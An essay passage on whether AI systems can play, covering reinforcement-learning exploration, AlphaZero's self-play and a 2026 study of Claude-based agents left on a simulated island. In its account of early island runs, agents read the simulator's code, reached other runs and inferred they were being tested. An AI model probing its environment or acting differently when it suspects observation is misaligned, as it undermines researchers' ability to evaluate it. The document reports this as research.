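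Turner later added a note that the argument concerns model-free policy gradient methods, in which training directly adjusts a system's tendencies to act and the system doesn't plan with a model of the world. The argument doesn't apply to the planner in the two-option example, which explicitly calculates expected reward. Turner also hadn't worked out what changes when reinforcement learning starts from a language model, which may already have been trained on a lot of text about rewards. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, reports that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

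We would learn little by fixing the learner's settings, removing the bonus and checking whether it still explores. According to *Two notions of a goal*, learning and acting are separate in this way once training has ended. If the learner never received the bonus as an input, it cannot detect the removal, so it will act exactly as before and pass the skip test for that reason alone.

A better experiment would test what the learner heads for. Turner points out that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If the new rooms in every training maze lay behind doors, training would have strengthened opening doors as much as finding new rooms. We could then let the learner choose between a door to a room it has just left and an open archway to a room it has never seen. If it takes the door, it is probably repeating a habit. The learner also needs some memory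 of where it has been, or it can't tell a new room from an old one.

If a learner repeatedly chose the archway and found unfamiliar routes to other new rooms, it would be seeking novelty in a fairly strong sense. But this would only show that it explores for the sake of exploring. Its behaviour would look more like play if it began doing new things with rooms it already knew.

Rewarding prediction error can also produce behaviour that is easy to mistake for fascination. A learner may stay for hours in front of a screen showing random static, because the next image is always unpredictable and the bonus never runs out. Engineers can avoid this by rewarding learning progress, or improvement in the system's predictions, because predictions of random static can't improve.

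### AlphaZero's practice games

Self-play has the strongest claim to be called play, since the system plays an actual game. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying human games. According to DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, the program began by playing at random and adjusted its neural network in response to wins, losses and draws. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 44 million training games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. The chess games took nine hours on 5,000 specialised chips, or about 1,360 games a second.

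For each position, the network produces a set of move probabilities, p, and a prediction of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The program uses these to guide a search through 800 simulated continuations. The search gives its own set of move probabilities, π, according to how often it examined each move. When the game ends, the training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual result, z, and adjusts the network to reduce

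(z − v)² − π · log p + a penalty for large settings

The first term measures how wrong the prediction was. If the network predicted 0.6 for a player that went on to lose, this term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, but if the player won, it is only 0.16. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search found. The corrections from each game therefore make the network better at later games.

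The engineers also have the program mix a little random noise into the network's move probabilities before each search, so that the search considers moves it might otherwise neglect. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), a later paper on alternative rules for chess, describes this noise as a way to encourage exploration during training.

During training, the program also chooses moves in proportion to how often the search examined them. If the 800 simulations were split 400, 300 and 100 among three moves, the program would play the second move three times in eight. In the matches Silver and colleagues used to measure its strength, it always played the move the search had examined most often.

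Practice games therefore differ in form from matches. They are more random and much faster, since a chess search took about 40 milliseconds in training, while the matches allowed a minute per move. The randomness gives the training algorithm more varied games to learn from, and the short searches save computing time, though an observer might think both sides were handicapping themselves. These differences technically meet Burghardt's criterion on form, but they are much weaker evidence of play than a monkey holding back its bite.

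The repetition is more convincing. Over millions of games, AlphaZero independently discovered the 12 openings most popular with human players and used them frequently. Some of the variety comes from the noise, but the network also changes during training, so it doesn't just repeat one game with random errors.

Without randomness, a fixed program can easily repeat itself. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe matches against an opponent with a fixed book of openings. They added a little randomness to AlphaZero's opening moves, which prevented duplicate games but also made it lose more often.

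Reimer's question about defeat is misleading here. A lost game might be a waste for someone playing for money, but a lost practice game isn't a waste for AlphaZero, only because training can use any result. The same network plays both sides, so it both wins and loses every game that isn't drawn.

The skip test is hard to run on AlphaZero itself, because it cannot decide during training whether to start another game. The software keeps starting games until training reaches 700,000 steps. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours, but training continued for another five. A person who kept practising after surpassing a champion might well love the game, but AlphaZero continued because engineers had set the length of the run. It could resign a match game, which was the closest it came to stopping by itself, but the engineers also set the threshold for resigning,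 an estimated win rate of 5 per cent.

The test is much easier to apply to the engineers. If they had had the trained network's settings, they could have copied them and skipped all 44 million games. The practice was a means to a strong program, and nothing in how AlphaZero works suggests that the program had another reason to play.

In the 2020 work on alternative rules, the training algorithm drew an average of 0.12 samples from each position in the practice games, so at least 88 per cent of positions never entered training. These positions were surplus practice material, but going unused doesn't make their function incomplete, because the program produced them in the same way and for the same purpose as the others, before the algorithm chose between them.

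### What engineers mean by "autotelic"

Some engineers call their systems autotelic. Colas and colleagues define autotelic agents as those that "generate their own goals and learning signals", which is not the same as acting for the sake of acting, though the word suggests it. A goal in this sense consists of a compact description, such as where a block should end up, and a function that measures progress towards it.

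In each cycle, the agent observes its surroundings, selects a goal and tries to achieve it. It then scores the attempt with that goal's scoring function and uses the score to improve its behaviour and, in more advanced versions, its choice of goals. It can also learn from an attempt by evaluating it afterwards against a different goal. For example, if a robot tries to push a block onto a red square but leaves it on a blue one, it can use the attempt as a successful example of pushing the block onto the blue square.

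These engineers, then, apply the word according to where a goal comes from, whereas Suits applied it according to whether the activity serves any further end. An activity can easily meet one criterion without meeting the other. A student who decides to learn 20 French words a day has set her own goal, but she may only want to pass an exam. A pianist may love playing a piece for its own sake even though her teacher chose it.

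Whether a system is autotelic in the engineers' sense can also depend on where we draw the boundary of the agent. At the start of each episode, a system called Agent57 automatically selects how to balance task reward against an exploration bonus. Its developers didn't describe this as choosing a goal, but Colas and colleagues observe that Agent57 becomes autotelic if we count the selection mechanism as part of the agent. Redrawing the boundary doesn't change what Agent57 does, so it can't turn work into play, though it may be a useful way to compare algorithms.

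In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) compare autotelic learning to free play, in which children discover things by themselves. They worry that an agent that decided everything alone would be useless and perhaps dangerous, so they want people to influence its goals through teaching. They compare this teaching to guided play, in which an adult steps in to make a child's discoveries more fruitful.

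Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) are also interested in how exploration can be useful later. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, they propose letting agents explore text-based worlds without any outside reward, then using the resulting skills on set tasks.

Colas and colleagues suggest testing trained agents on later tasks, but say that success there is only a proxy and not the explicit objective of the earlier learning. Likewise, they say, evolution produced human skill learning without aiming it at any particular future task. This helps the case for calling the agents' activity play, because developers can hope for a useful robot without that being the agent's own reason for stacking blocks.

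### Testing a self-set goal

How the agent selects its goals is better evidence. Many agents select goals by learning progress. Suppose that over its last hundred attempts a robot's success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent at stacking blocks, but stayed at 98 per cent at pushing them and at zero at lifting a bolted-down table. The robot will mostly practise stacking because that is the task it is improving at.

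If someone copies a finished stacking skill into the robot, its success rate will be 98 per cent and no longer rising, so it will drop stacking and look for something else to improve. It fails the skip test in much the same way as Tom, who played chess to sleep better, because it took up stacking only to improve its skill. A child who can already stack blocks well may still spend the afternoon stacking them.

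An agent that selects goals at random would return to stacking as often after receiving the skill as before. It would technically pass the test, but it would return to any other goal on its list at the same rate, so the result doesn't suggest a particular interest in stacking. A more interesting case would be an agent that kept returning to a mastered goal when it had others to choose from, and kept finding new ways to pursue it.

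These agents have more of the outward marks of play than the planner does. They stack blocks that nobody needs, and they return to the same kinds of goal from different starting points. Their early attempts are also awkward, although we would expect that from a beginner, and there is often no serious version of the behaviour to compare them with.

### Newer agents that put goals into words

More recent systems use language models to write or select goals. *HERAKLES* (2025), which introduces a method for such agents, still describes autotelic agents as training on their own goals for continuous self-improvement. Its agent learns overall strategies and detailed skills together, and the researchers ask, among other things, whether it can achieve new goals without further training. Here too, "autotelic" has its engineering sense, in which the purpose of the activity is later competence.

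The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* extends ReAct, in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting, by having the model also write its own task. An exploration bonus rewards individual actions, whereas a language model can set itself a whole project in a sentence. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, point out that task writing is a fixed stage in this agent's software. The agent writes a task when it reaches that stage, much as AlphaZero starts another game, although the content of the task may still be informative. They also observe that in the older curiosity-driven and autotelic methods, engineers still build the signal or goal generator that determines what counts as progress.

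*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models choose goals as people do when no particular choice is rewarded. It compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions to attempt, selected two or four ingredients in order, and learned whether the recipe had worked. Some recipes helped with others. Afterwards, players took a surprise test on all the potions, including two that they had never been able to choose but could work out from the rest.

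People explored gradually, and different people chose different goals. They received no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes and didn't know about the test, so they probably made the effort because they were interested in learning them. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly poorly, and runs of the same model varied little. Asking some of the models to reason step by step, or to answer as the student participants might, helped only a little.

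Brewing the same potion repeatedly is closer to stereotypy than to play. But the models may have taken the instructions to mean that they should succeed as often as possible, in which case repeating a known recipe is sensible. The main comparison used models from 2025, though a check with the newer GPT-5.4, which played through the same kind of online interface as the people, led to the same conclusions. The models could only choose among six potions and couldn't invent a goal, so the experiment can't show what a model would do in a more open setting.

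None of the systems from the planner to the self-directed robot is a good case of play, although self-set goals come closest.

| | Planner | Learner with exploration bonus | AlphaZero in self-play | Agent with self-set goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incomplete function** | No: one try supplies all the information it is for | Partly: exploring usually supplies useful experience, but not in the last round | Depends on the purpose: no rival loses, but the game fully serves training | Partly: nobody needs the stacked blocks, but the attempt serves training |
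| **Voluntary or autotelic** | Voluntary only in a loose sense: the calculation selects the try as a means | Unclear: it leaves the safe option, perhaps for the bonus or from habit | Hardly: it chooses moves, but software starts every game | Loosely voluntary: it selects the goal, often for the progress it brings |
| **Modified form** | No: a try is the same action as any later choice | Not shown: exploring may use ordinary actions, and odd ones may be noise | Only to the letter: games are faster and more random, to help training | Unclear: early attempts are awkward, but often have no serious version |
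| **Repeated but not stereotyped** | No: one try settles the question | Sometimes: it may vary its visits, or get stuck watching static | Yes: it plays millions of varied games | Often: it returns to similar goals from different starting points |
| **Relaxed context** | Uninformative: it stops near the deadline only because information loses its use | Uninformative: it has no needs, and the bonus can outweigh the deadline | Uninformative: practice is its assigned work, with nothing more urgent to interrupt it | Uninformative: it has no outside task in training for the behaviour to give way to |
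| **Skip test** | Fails: it doesn't explore once it has the answer | Mixed: a learner that adds up reward stops if it has the bonus already, but a trained habit may continue | Not testable on the program, which can't decline; the engineers would skip the games | Fails if it selects goals for progress; a pass by random selection shows no reason to continue |
| **Verdict** | Not play | Exploration, with no good evidence of play | Practice, not play | Practice with some marks of play |

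## Judging an AI agent left on an island without a task

A robot that practises stacking because its success rate is rising is following a measure that engineers built in. In *Is this machine playing?* (October 2026), Cloos and colleagues at MIT gave their agents no such measure. They put language-model agents on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with no task and no score. The agents built sundials, bowled with a rock and worked out how to juggle. These agents are much better candidates for play than a chess program in training, though they had more instructions than "no task" suggests.

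### The island and its instructions

Each agent, called Eko, was Claude Code (Anthropic's assistant for programmers) running on the model Claude Opus 4.7, with a simulated body and a folder of text files for memory. Thirteen of these agents each had a copy of the island to themselves.

The island has platforms of different heights and a tall column called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring that the agent can carry. The agent reads a list of each object's name, position, size and colour instead of seeing images. It can move, stop, jump, pick things up, place them and throw them. If the rock lands hard enough, extra cubes appear, an effect the designers left for the agents to discover.

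Every hour, the software cleared the agent's conversation and reset the island to its starting state. It preserved only the folder, where the agent kept one file of events and another of knowledge and techniques. After a reset, an agent that had built a tower found only its notes about it.

On their project page, Cloos and colleagues describe the agent as having "a curious disposition and no goal". The disposition came from a persona file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent as loving to explore and learn new things and includes the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." The knowledge file also opened with instructions, including one to correct a belief as soon as the agent has disproved it.

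The software started each hour with the word "Begin". Whenever the agent ended its turn, the software replied: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

In Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026), Nathan Cloos explains that the team wanted as few constraints as possible, to see what such agents do when nobody tells them what to do. But according to a caption in the paper, the researchers ask the agent "to be curious and to explore". The agents were therefore more like children whose teacher sends them into the woods to explore than like children with a free afternoon.

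The researchers also cut the agents off from the internet and from the simulator's code. In early runs without this barrier, some agents read the code or found and interacted with other runs. Others inferred from the folders they saw that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. An agent that suspects it is being tested may have another reason to perform for observers, so the barrier makes the later runs better evidence.

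### What the agents did, and what other models did

Agent 9 failed to jump onto the Spire in its first attempt, then got there by standing on the rock and some cubes. It spelled its name in 31 cubes, threw the ring into the sea by mistake and built a heart on the ground as a memorial to it. Later it set up ten cubes as bowling pins. It also managed to wear the ring by putting it at the fixed spot where agents reappear after walking off the island, then stepping off the edge. From hour 15 onwards it mostly laid a different pattern on the ground each hour, including several constellations.

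The other agents started from the same conditions but spent their time differently. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire, and four built a tower of at least ten cubes. Agent 12 never got onto a raised platform. It had falsely noted as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it spent most of its run making pictures on the ground.

Some agents also did nothing for a while. In hour 17, after building a spiral galaxy, agent 9 wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge. It answered each message telling it to continue with a single full stop.

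The team repeated the experiment, with the same persona file and the same thirty hours, using five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. These agents did much less. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time working on their files or resting.

A language model then searched all the records for episodes of play. It found 495 in the thirteen Claude runs, 112 in the five Kimi runs and 75 in the five GPT-5.5 runs, or about 38, 22 and 15 per run. The differences may not be due only to the models being tested, because each ran inside its own company's coding assistant, with that assistant's default instructions and tools.

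### Four signatures of play

Cloos and colleagues base their case on four features that they call signatures of play. Their records contain many examples of each:

- Self-made rules. Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes, which it called sentinels, and tried to hop all the way round from cube to cube without touching the ground.
- Recurrence with variation. Agent 12 made a picture in each of twenty-five consecutive hours. It would check its list of earlier pictures and choose something that was missing, such as a sailboat to go with its anchor.
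- Make-believe. Agent 10 laid out twelve cubes as a clock face and, when the real time reached 16:00, went to stand in line with the four as the hour hand.
- Goals held lightly. Agent 1 carried the ring up the Spire to decorate the top, but it didn't fit. After failing at a second spot as well, the agent left the ring on a lower platform and called it a proper monument there.

The researchers treat the last signature, "flexible self-direction", as evidence that the agents acted for the sake of the activity. To compare Claude models of different strengths, they had a judge rate each episode from 0 to 100 on every signature. In the judge's instructions for flexible self-direction, someone who decides to build a tower, widens its base when it wobbles and finishes it scores 50. Someone who starts a tower, turns it into a bridge and then extends the bridge into a branching structure scores 100.

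This rating measures how readily the builder changes goals. A child who builds the same tower every afternoon because she loves building it would score about 50, while someone who keeps changing the design to impress a visitor could score 100. The rating therefore can't replace the skip test.

The search for episodes also used a broader version of the first signature that counts any new goal an agent sets itself. The first episode in the catalogue is agent 1's five-hour effort to climb the Spire. The agent set itself this goal, but it used every available method, so it wasn't following an unnecessary rule.

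Claude Opus 5 judged the comparison of Claude models. It gave Opus 4.7 about five times the score of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each signature over ten hours. A bias towards Claude models in general can't explain this gap, since both are Claude models. But Opus 4.7 probably also explains itself better, which could have raised its scores because the judge used the agents' words to interpret their actions. The judge was told to count only actions with a visible result on the island, which limits this problem.

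Cloos and colleagues do not report how often human observers agree with the judge, which would be useful to know. The gorilla study did report how well its two observers agreed.

### Fifty cycles in 2.4 seconds

In agent 10's twenty-second hour, its notes listed juggling two cubes as an unsolved challenge. In an earlier attempt, it had thrown both cubes straight up, about a tenth of a second apart, and caught the first. While it was putting that cube down, the second fell past it.

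The agent now planned to rethrow each cube immediately after catching it. It wrote a program that threw cube A, waited a tenth of a second, threw cube B, waited 2.5 seconds for them to come down and then began catching and rethrowing. The program logged three successful cycles, then ten out of ten. The agent recorded that it had "cracked" two-cube juggling and that both cubes had stayed in the air throughout. After failing with three cubes, it built a "Juggler's Monument" from the rock, the ring and five cubes.

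The agent seemed to have finished for the session, but then proposed running fifty cycles to see whether a "latent failure mode" would emerge. The program reported fifty successes out of fifty in 2.4 seconds.

A cube thrown at that speed takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come back, so the result was impossible. The agent noticed this immediately and worked out what had happened. A cube stays within reach for about 80 milliseconds after a throw, and the program didn't pause between cycles, so it was grabbing each cube back just after letting go. Only the first cycle, which followed the 2.5-second wait, was genuine. The other 49 were what the agent called "feint catches", as were probably nine of the catches in its earlier ten out of ten.

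The agent added a 1.4-second pause between cycles but failed on the second because the cube was still out of reach. With a 2.4-second pause, it completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. It had been instructed not to delete old entries from the event file, so it added a new one declaring the fifty-cycle record invalid. It also replaced the faulty recipe in its knowledge file.

Cloos and colleagues offer this as a stark example of activity pursued for its own sake. The behaviour suggests that the agent had a standard for what counts as juggling. If all it needed was a note of fifty successful cycles, it could have kept the one it had, since nobody was checking. This resembles the lusory attitude, because the agent gave up an easier way of reaching fifty for one that met its own standard.

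But a coding assistant has other reasons to behave like this. Programmers want an assistant that notices when a test has passed for the wrong reason, and an assistant that notices an impossible running time in payroll software should also notice one in a juggling program. The knowledge file also contained an instruction to correct disproved beliefs. These reasons could explain the whole correction even if the agent had no attachment to juggling. The episode is therefore better evidence that the agent took its rule seriously than of why it was juggling.

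### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, the researchers gave each agent four tasks, one at a time, with an hour for each. They gave the same tasks to thirteen agents with no experience of the island.

| Task | Agents with thirty hours on the island | Agents with none |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
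| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | similar overall, but two agents reached only 4 cubes | similar overall, and every agent got above 4 cubes |

The island starts with twelve cubes, enough for two five-cube towers, so an agent has to make extra cubes with the rock to build more. Both groups used the same underlying model, and only the notes differed.

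To check that the notes made the difference, the researchers deleted specific ones. Agent 2 averaged six towers with all its notes and two without any mention of the rock trick, while its results on the other tasks stayed the same. Agent 7 had wrongly noted that cubes don't stack reliably when placed and should be thrown instead. It built taller towers once that note was gone. The researchers ran each version five times per task, but with only three agents, which they had selected. The tests show convincingly that these notes affected these agents' performance, but they show less about how often such notes help or harm.

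One technique surprised even the designers. In its sixth hour, agent 1 threw a cube upwards during a jump, and the cube reached a height of 32.24, about six units more than it had predicted. It suspected that the cube was picking up speed from its own body. If so, a throw made while falling should go lower than one made standing still. The standing throw had reached 19.55, and the falling throw reached 16.27. The simulator's code contains this rule:

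launch velocity = throw velocity + 6 upwards + 0.35 × the agent's own velocity

An upward throw is therefore stronger when the body is rising and weaker when it is falling. OpenAI's Codex added the last term while writing the simulator's code, though the researchers hadn't asked for it. Six of the thirteen agents discovered the effect. When the researchers erased it from agent 1's notes, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a cube on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the other task, probably because it went back to placing them by hand.

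In the ČT24 report *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, Cloos calls the learning causal evidence that Eko's play resembles human and animal play in more than appearance. He thinks they share some basic causal mechanisms. But agents ordered to survey the island for thirty hours would presumably also have learned useful things, and their surveying would have been work. The experiment has no such group for comparison. Its results show that undirected activity can teach an agent something, but they don't help decide whether the activity was play.

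The velocity test is also closer to exploration than to play in Hutt's sense, since the agent was finding out what throwing does. In a Ukrainian news report, 24 Канал's *ШІ лишили на віртуальному острові без завдань і правил*, Daniela Rus, another of the researchers, defines play more broadly, as essentially seeking novelty and satisfying curiosity. The velocity test counts as play under that definition, but so would much laboratory research.

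### Eko and the five criteria

Two of the four signatures correspond fairly directly to Burghardt's criteria: recurrence with variation is his fourth, and acting for its own sake belongs to his second. The other two, self-made rules and make-believe, are evidence of modified form, which is his third. The signatures omit his remaining criteria, incomplete function and relaxed context, so the judge could give an episode full marks without anyone considering either.

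Whether the function is incomplete depends on the activity. The velocity test and the search for a route up the Spire served their normal function, since each answered a question. But nobody needed a picture of a sailboat made of cubes, or the cube that agent 1 wore as a hat after it happened to land on its head. These activities meet the criterion unless we count keeping busy as their purpose. The software had asked the agents to continue, and any activity would fulfil that request.

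Form is harder to judge because much of what the agents did has no serious version. Bowling with a rock, for example, is a simplified form of something that is already a game. Hopping between sentinels is a clearer case, since the agent normally walked when it only needed to get somewhere, and hopping is harder and more elaborate. The same agents also built towers during the one-hour tasks, and these serious versions could easily be compared with the towers from their free hours because the simulator records every movement.

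Repetition is the strongest part of the case. In hour 6, agent 1 threw cubes up and missed every catch. In hour 9 it threw a cube, walked away and got back in time to catch it, first after a round trip of eleven metres and then after one of twenty-three. By hour 28 it had a cube, the rock and the ring in the air together. The throwing has a recognisable core and varies much more than the octopuses' behaviour with their floating cap.

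However, Agent 12 chose new pictures by looking for gaps in a list in its notes, so the variety of its pictures may partly reflect a habit of completing lists. The hourly reset also removed everything the agents had built, which encouraged them to start again.

Agent 9's run resembles the change from exploring to playing in Hutt's experiment. In its first thirteen hours, the agent ran most of the experiments the paper describes, and then it used familiar objects to make constellations. But this is one run, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

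The agents chose their activities fairly freely, so they meet Burghardt's second criterion on its broad reading. It is much less clear whether they continued freely. According to Cloos and colleagues, the model often said it was done and ended its turn. The software then told it to carry on, and its standing instructions warned it not to waste time going back and forth with this automatic message. In hour 5, agent 1 twice declared the session finished before announcing that it would turn a platform into a "block garden" and moving all twelve cubes there. The automatic messages probably led to more play than the agents would have started by themselves, as would dangling a string in front of a kitten each time it lay down.

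Ending a turn doesn't show that the agent would have preferred to stop, since coding assistants normally end their turn to wait for the next request. Agent 9's full stops show that an agent could decline to do anything. But when the researchers tried long runs without hourly resets, the agents grew less active after a few hours and often ended up idle. The thirty hours of varied activity therefore resulted partly from how the researchers set up the experiment.

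The relaxed context is uninformative here, as it was for AlphaZero, because the researchers never placed an urgent demand on the free agents. One of the later tasks happens to give a hint. An agent with no experience of the island built two five-cube towers and concluded that it couldn't build more with twelve cubes. It then tried jumping and throwing, and set itself the "fun challenge" of climbing a platform to fetch the rock. When the rock produced a new cube, the agent returned to the task and ended up with five towers.

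Work would replace play in just this way. But the transcript is a single case, and the researchers included it to show how an agent discovers the rock trick.

Agent 1's juggling and agent 12's pictures can plausibly meet all five criteria if "voluntary" is read broadly and a lack of demands is enough to make the context relaxed. The scheduled learners all fell short of this. It remains unclear whether the agents did these things for their own sake, because they never had the chance to stop for good.

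### Acting out a story about play

The model may instead have been enacting a role. Language models learn from human writing, which includes castaway stories and many descriptions of children's games. A model told that it is a curious being in its own world may simply produce what such a character would do next. Some episodes closely resemble literature. Infobae describes an agent that announced it would build a henge, built it, and then tried to build a tower, which collapsed. It arranged three of the fallen cubes, called the result "Hubris" and left it as evidence. Another agent fell into the sea, came back at the centre of the island and treated the fall as the end of a pilgrimage to its own temple.

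The persona file is an obvious possible explanation for the behaviour, so the researchers ran five more Claude Opus 4.7 agents without it and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents had the file and did far less. The file therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for the behaviour.

This result is weaker than it first appears. The measure is coarse because it only records which activities from a fixed list the agents mentioned in their notes, and the catalogue of play episodes doesn't include the five runs. The agents still had the instructions in their memory files and the message telling them to continue. A model's training may also have given it a curious character, and it would still be playing that role without the file.

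Cloos and colleagues reply that replaying memorised examples can't be the whole explanation. The agents were in a world they had never seen, and they learned things there that helped them later. This is a good answer to the idea that they were copying particular stories, but a weaker one to the idea that they were improvising a character. An actor improvising a castaway on an unfamiliar stage also has to learn which rocks will bear her weight, and what she learns will help her the next night.

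Enacting a role doesn't rule out play, either. Children who play pirates learned about pirates from stories, and pretending is a large part of human play. But the model may resemble an actor hired to portray a child at play, who moves as the child does but is working. To tell the actor from the child, we would need to know what each does when no one is giving instructions.

UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks* reports that Eunice Yiu, a Berkeley cognitive scientist outside the research team, told MIT Technology Review she was impressed and thinks the models may be playing. But she doesn't think the paper establishes this, and she wants more evidence about the cognitive functions behind the behaviour. The researchers say they haven't identified the mechanisms that produce it.

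A Russian news item, *Без задания и награды* (2026), points out that the paper hasn't been peer-reviewed and that the island is a deliberately narrow setting. It also asks whether the paper describes the prompts, memory and scoring precisely enough for another team to reproduce the result.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The easiest improvement would be to include records that the judge should reject. Researchers could mix records of free hours with records of agents doing assigned jobs, remove the instructions from both, and have human observers and a model from another company rate them alongside the original judge. If the working agents scored nearly as high as the free ones, the signatures would mostly reflect how these models go about any activity.

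An agent on the island may be enacting a role suggested by the words it reads. Its list of objects includes a "Spire", a "Peak" and a "Ring", names that suggest climbing and ceremony. To test this, researchers could replace the names with meaningless codes and add a persona file that describes a patient caretaker who likes routine. An agent that mainly enacts a role should then behave very differently. If it still invented rules and returned to its games with variations, role enactment would be a poorer explanation, although the behaviour could still come from a trained tendency.

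Running the agents without the "continue" message would test whether they go on freely. If nothing replaced the message, though, a run could end after one reply, because the agent would be waiting for a user. The software could instead send a plain description of the island every minute, whatever the agent was doing, and let the agent leave permanently, as in the test suggested for Szeider's agents. If the agents left within minutes, that would show that the message had been the main thing keeping them going. If they stayed for hours and kept juggling, they would have done so despite a real chance to stop.

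The best test of whether agents play in order to learn is to give them the knowledge first. Researchers would give a new agent another agent's complete notes on the island, including every route and technique, and some time to check them. They would first remove any descriptions of games and pictures, which the new agent might treat as suggestions. They would then compare the new agent with one that started without notes.

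Suppose agents without notes spend 30 per cent of their time on experiments and 40 per cent on games and pictures. Agents with the notes should spend much less time on experiments, perhaps 5 per cent, because they have little left to find out. If time on games and pictures fell as sharply, those activities were probably a way of getting to know the island. If it stayed at 40 per cent, or rose to fill the time freed from experiments, the agents would have passed the skip test for learning. They might still be making games and pictures to comply with the "continue" message, so the researchers should also run this test without it.

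## Whose purpose counts, and does play need feeling?

Suppose the agents on the island passed all these tests. They could leave for good but stayed to juggle, and they kept juggling when they had nothing left to learn. A sceptic could still refuse to call it play, whatever their behaviour. The sceptic might argue that people built the system for a purpose, so whatever it does is a means to that purpose, or that play has to feel like something and a machine may feel nothing.

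### The maker's purpose and the agent's own

The first objection is most natural when engineers have deliberately built in a drive to explore. If they give a robot a curiosity bonus because they want it to be capable, its poking at objects serves their end, and an activity that serves a further end is instrumental.

The obvious reply is that this argument would also rule out children's play. If play benefited young animals, natural selection kept the urge to play because of that benefit, so a girl damming a stream would also be serving an end outside the activity. But she can clearly be damming it for its own sake, because the evolved function of her play isn't her motive.

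Biologists can claim both that an animal's play has an evolutionary function and that the animal plays for the sake of playing. In 2019 Annika Reinhold, Michael Brecht and colleagues in Berlin reported teaching rats to play hide-and-seek. In a press text by Weigmann, Brecht suggested that rats are good at the game because they use it to practise behaviour that matters in evolution. The team also thought the rats were probably playing for the sake of the game.

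Evolution, however, has no intentions, whereas the engineers want a capable robot. A fairer comparison would involve someone with a purpose. Suppose a father buys his daughter blocks because he has read that they help with maths. She stacks them because she likes stacking, and his reason doesn't become hers. He only supplied the blocks, while the engineers made the robot's drive. But people bred retrievers to bring back shot birds, so a retriever that keeps fetching a tennis ball is acting on a drive that breeders selected for their own use. Most people would still say that the dog is playing.

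A maker's intention can become the agent's own if the agent knows about it and acts on it. If the girl notices that stacking pleases her father, she may start doing it to please him. A robot with a simple curiosity bonus can't do this, because it doesn't know that engineers exist. A language model can, since its developers trained it to work out what people want and provide it. The objection is therefore more serious for the island agents than for the robot, even though nobody gave them a curiosity bonus.

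Researchers could test this by telling some agents that the records of their free time will help improve future models, and telling others that nobody will read the records. To keep the second statement true, a program would count the activities and the researchers would then delete those records unread. If both groups juggled equally often, they probably weren't juggling out of a wish to be useful.

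Engineers can also set the schedule. This affects whether the agent starts an activity freely, but it doesn't by itself determine the agent's reason for what it does in that time. The Berlin researchers decided when each round of hide-and-seek began, but a rat they had found could still run off and hide again. A schedule matters more if it leaves the agent no choice. AlphaZero never decides whether to begin a practice game, so even if it preferred playing to stopping, that couldn't change what it does.

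Finally, engineers can remove the drive once training ends. If they delete it as soon as it stops being useful, that is good evidence of why they wanted it, but it doesn't change what the system was doing beforehand. If a man lost his love of chess after a stroke, he would still have played for love of it before.

How closely a drive tracks its own usefulness matters more than who made it. A kitten's urge to play varies with its age and safety, but as far as anyone knows it doesn't switch off when the kitten's hunting stops improving. A robot that chooses goals by how quickly it is improving at them stops choosing to stack blocks when it stops getting better at it. The robot's own motive depends on that improvement, which counts against calling the stacking play. It would count equally against calling a kitten's behaviour play if the kitten had evolved the same kind of motive.

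Cloos and colleagues point out that the island agents had no reward available during the runs to indicate which activities were worth pursuing. Anthropic wanted a useful assistant and the researchers wanted an experiment, but neither purpose explains why agent 9 took up bowling. If it bowled only to comply with the message to continue, however, compliance would be the agent's own purpose.

### Rats that chirp when tickled

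The second objection is that play requires enjoyment, or at least some subjective experience. Most of the evidence linking play to feeling comes from mammals, and some of the best-known comes from rats.

When young rats play, they often make short chirps at about 50 kHz, which is too high for people to hear. They make longer calls at about 22 kHz when they are frightened or defeated. In *Laughing Rats?*, a reprint of a 1999 article, Panksepp and Burgdorf (2010) describe tickling rats and listening to them with a bat detector. The person counting the chirps didn't know which condition each rat was in.

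In the first experiment, 31 young rats chirped most when the experimenter turned them over and tickled their whole body, less when he tickled only the front of the back, and least when he tickled only the rear. At about six weeks of age, rats that had touched a partner's back more often in play also chirped more when tickled the next day. The correlation was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but it had disappeared two weeks later. In a separate comparison, 17-day-old rats averaged 48 chirps in 15 seconds of tickling, compared with 15 chirps for rats aged seven to nine months.

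A chirp could be a reflex, so what the rats did to get tickled is better evidence. The researchers put a young rat in one corner of a box and a hand in the opposite corner, and tickled the rat whenever it came close. Over five trials, the rats' average time to reach the hand fell from 19.2 seconds to 6.9.

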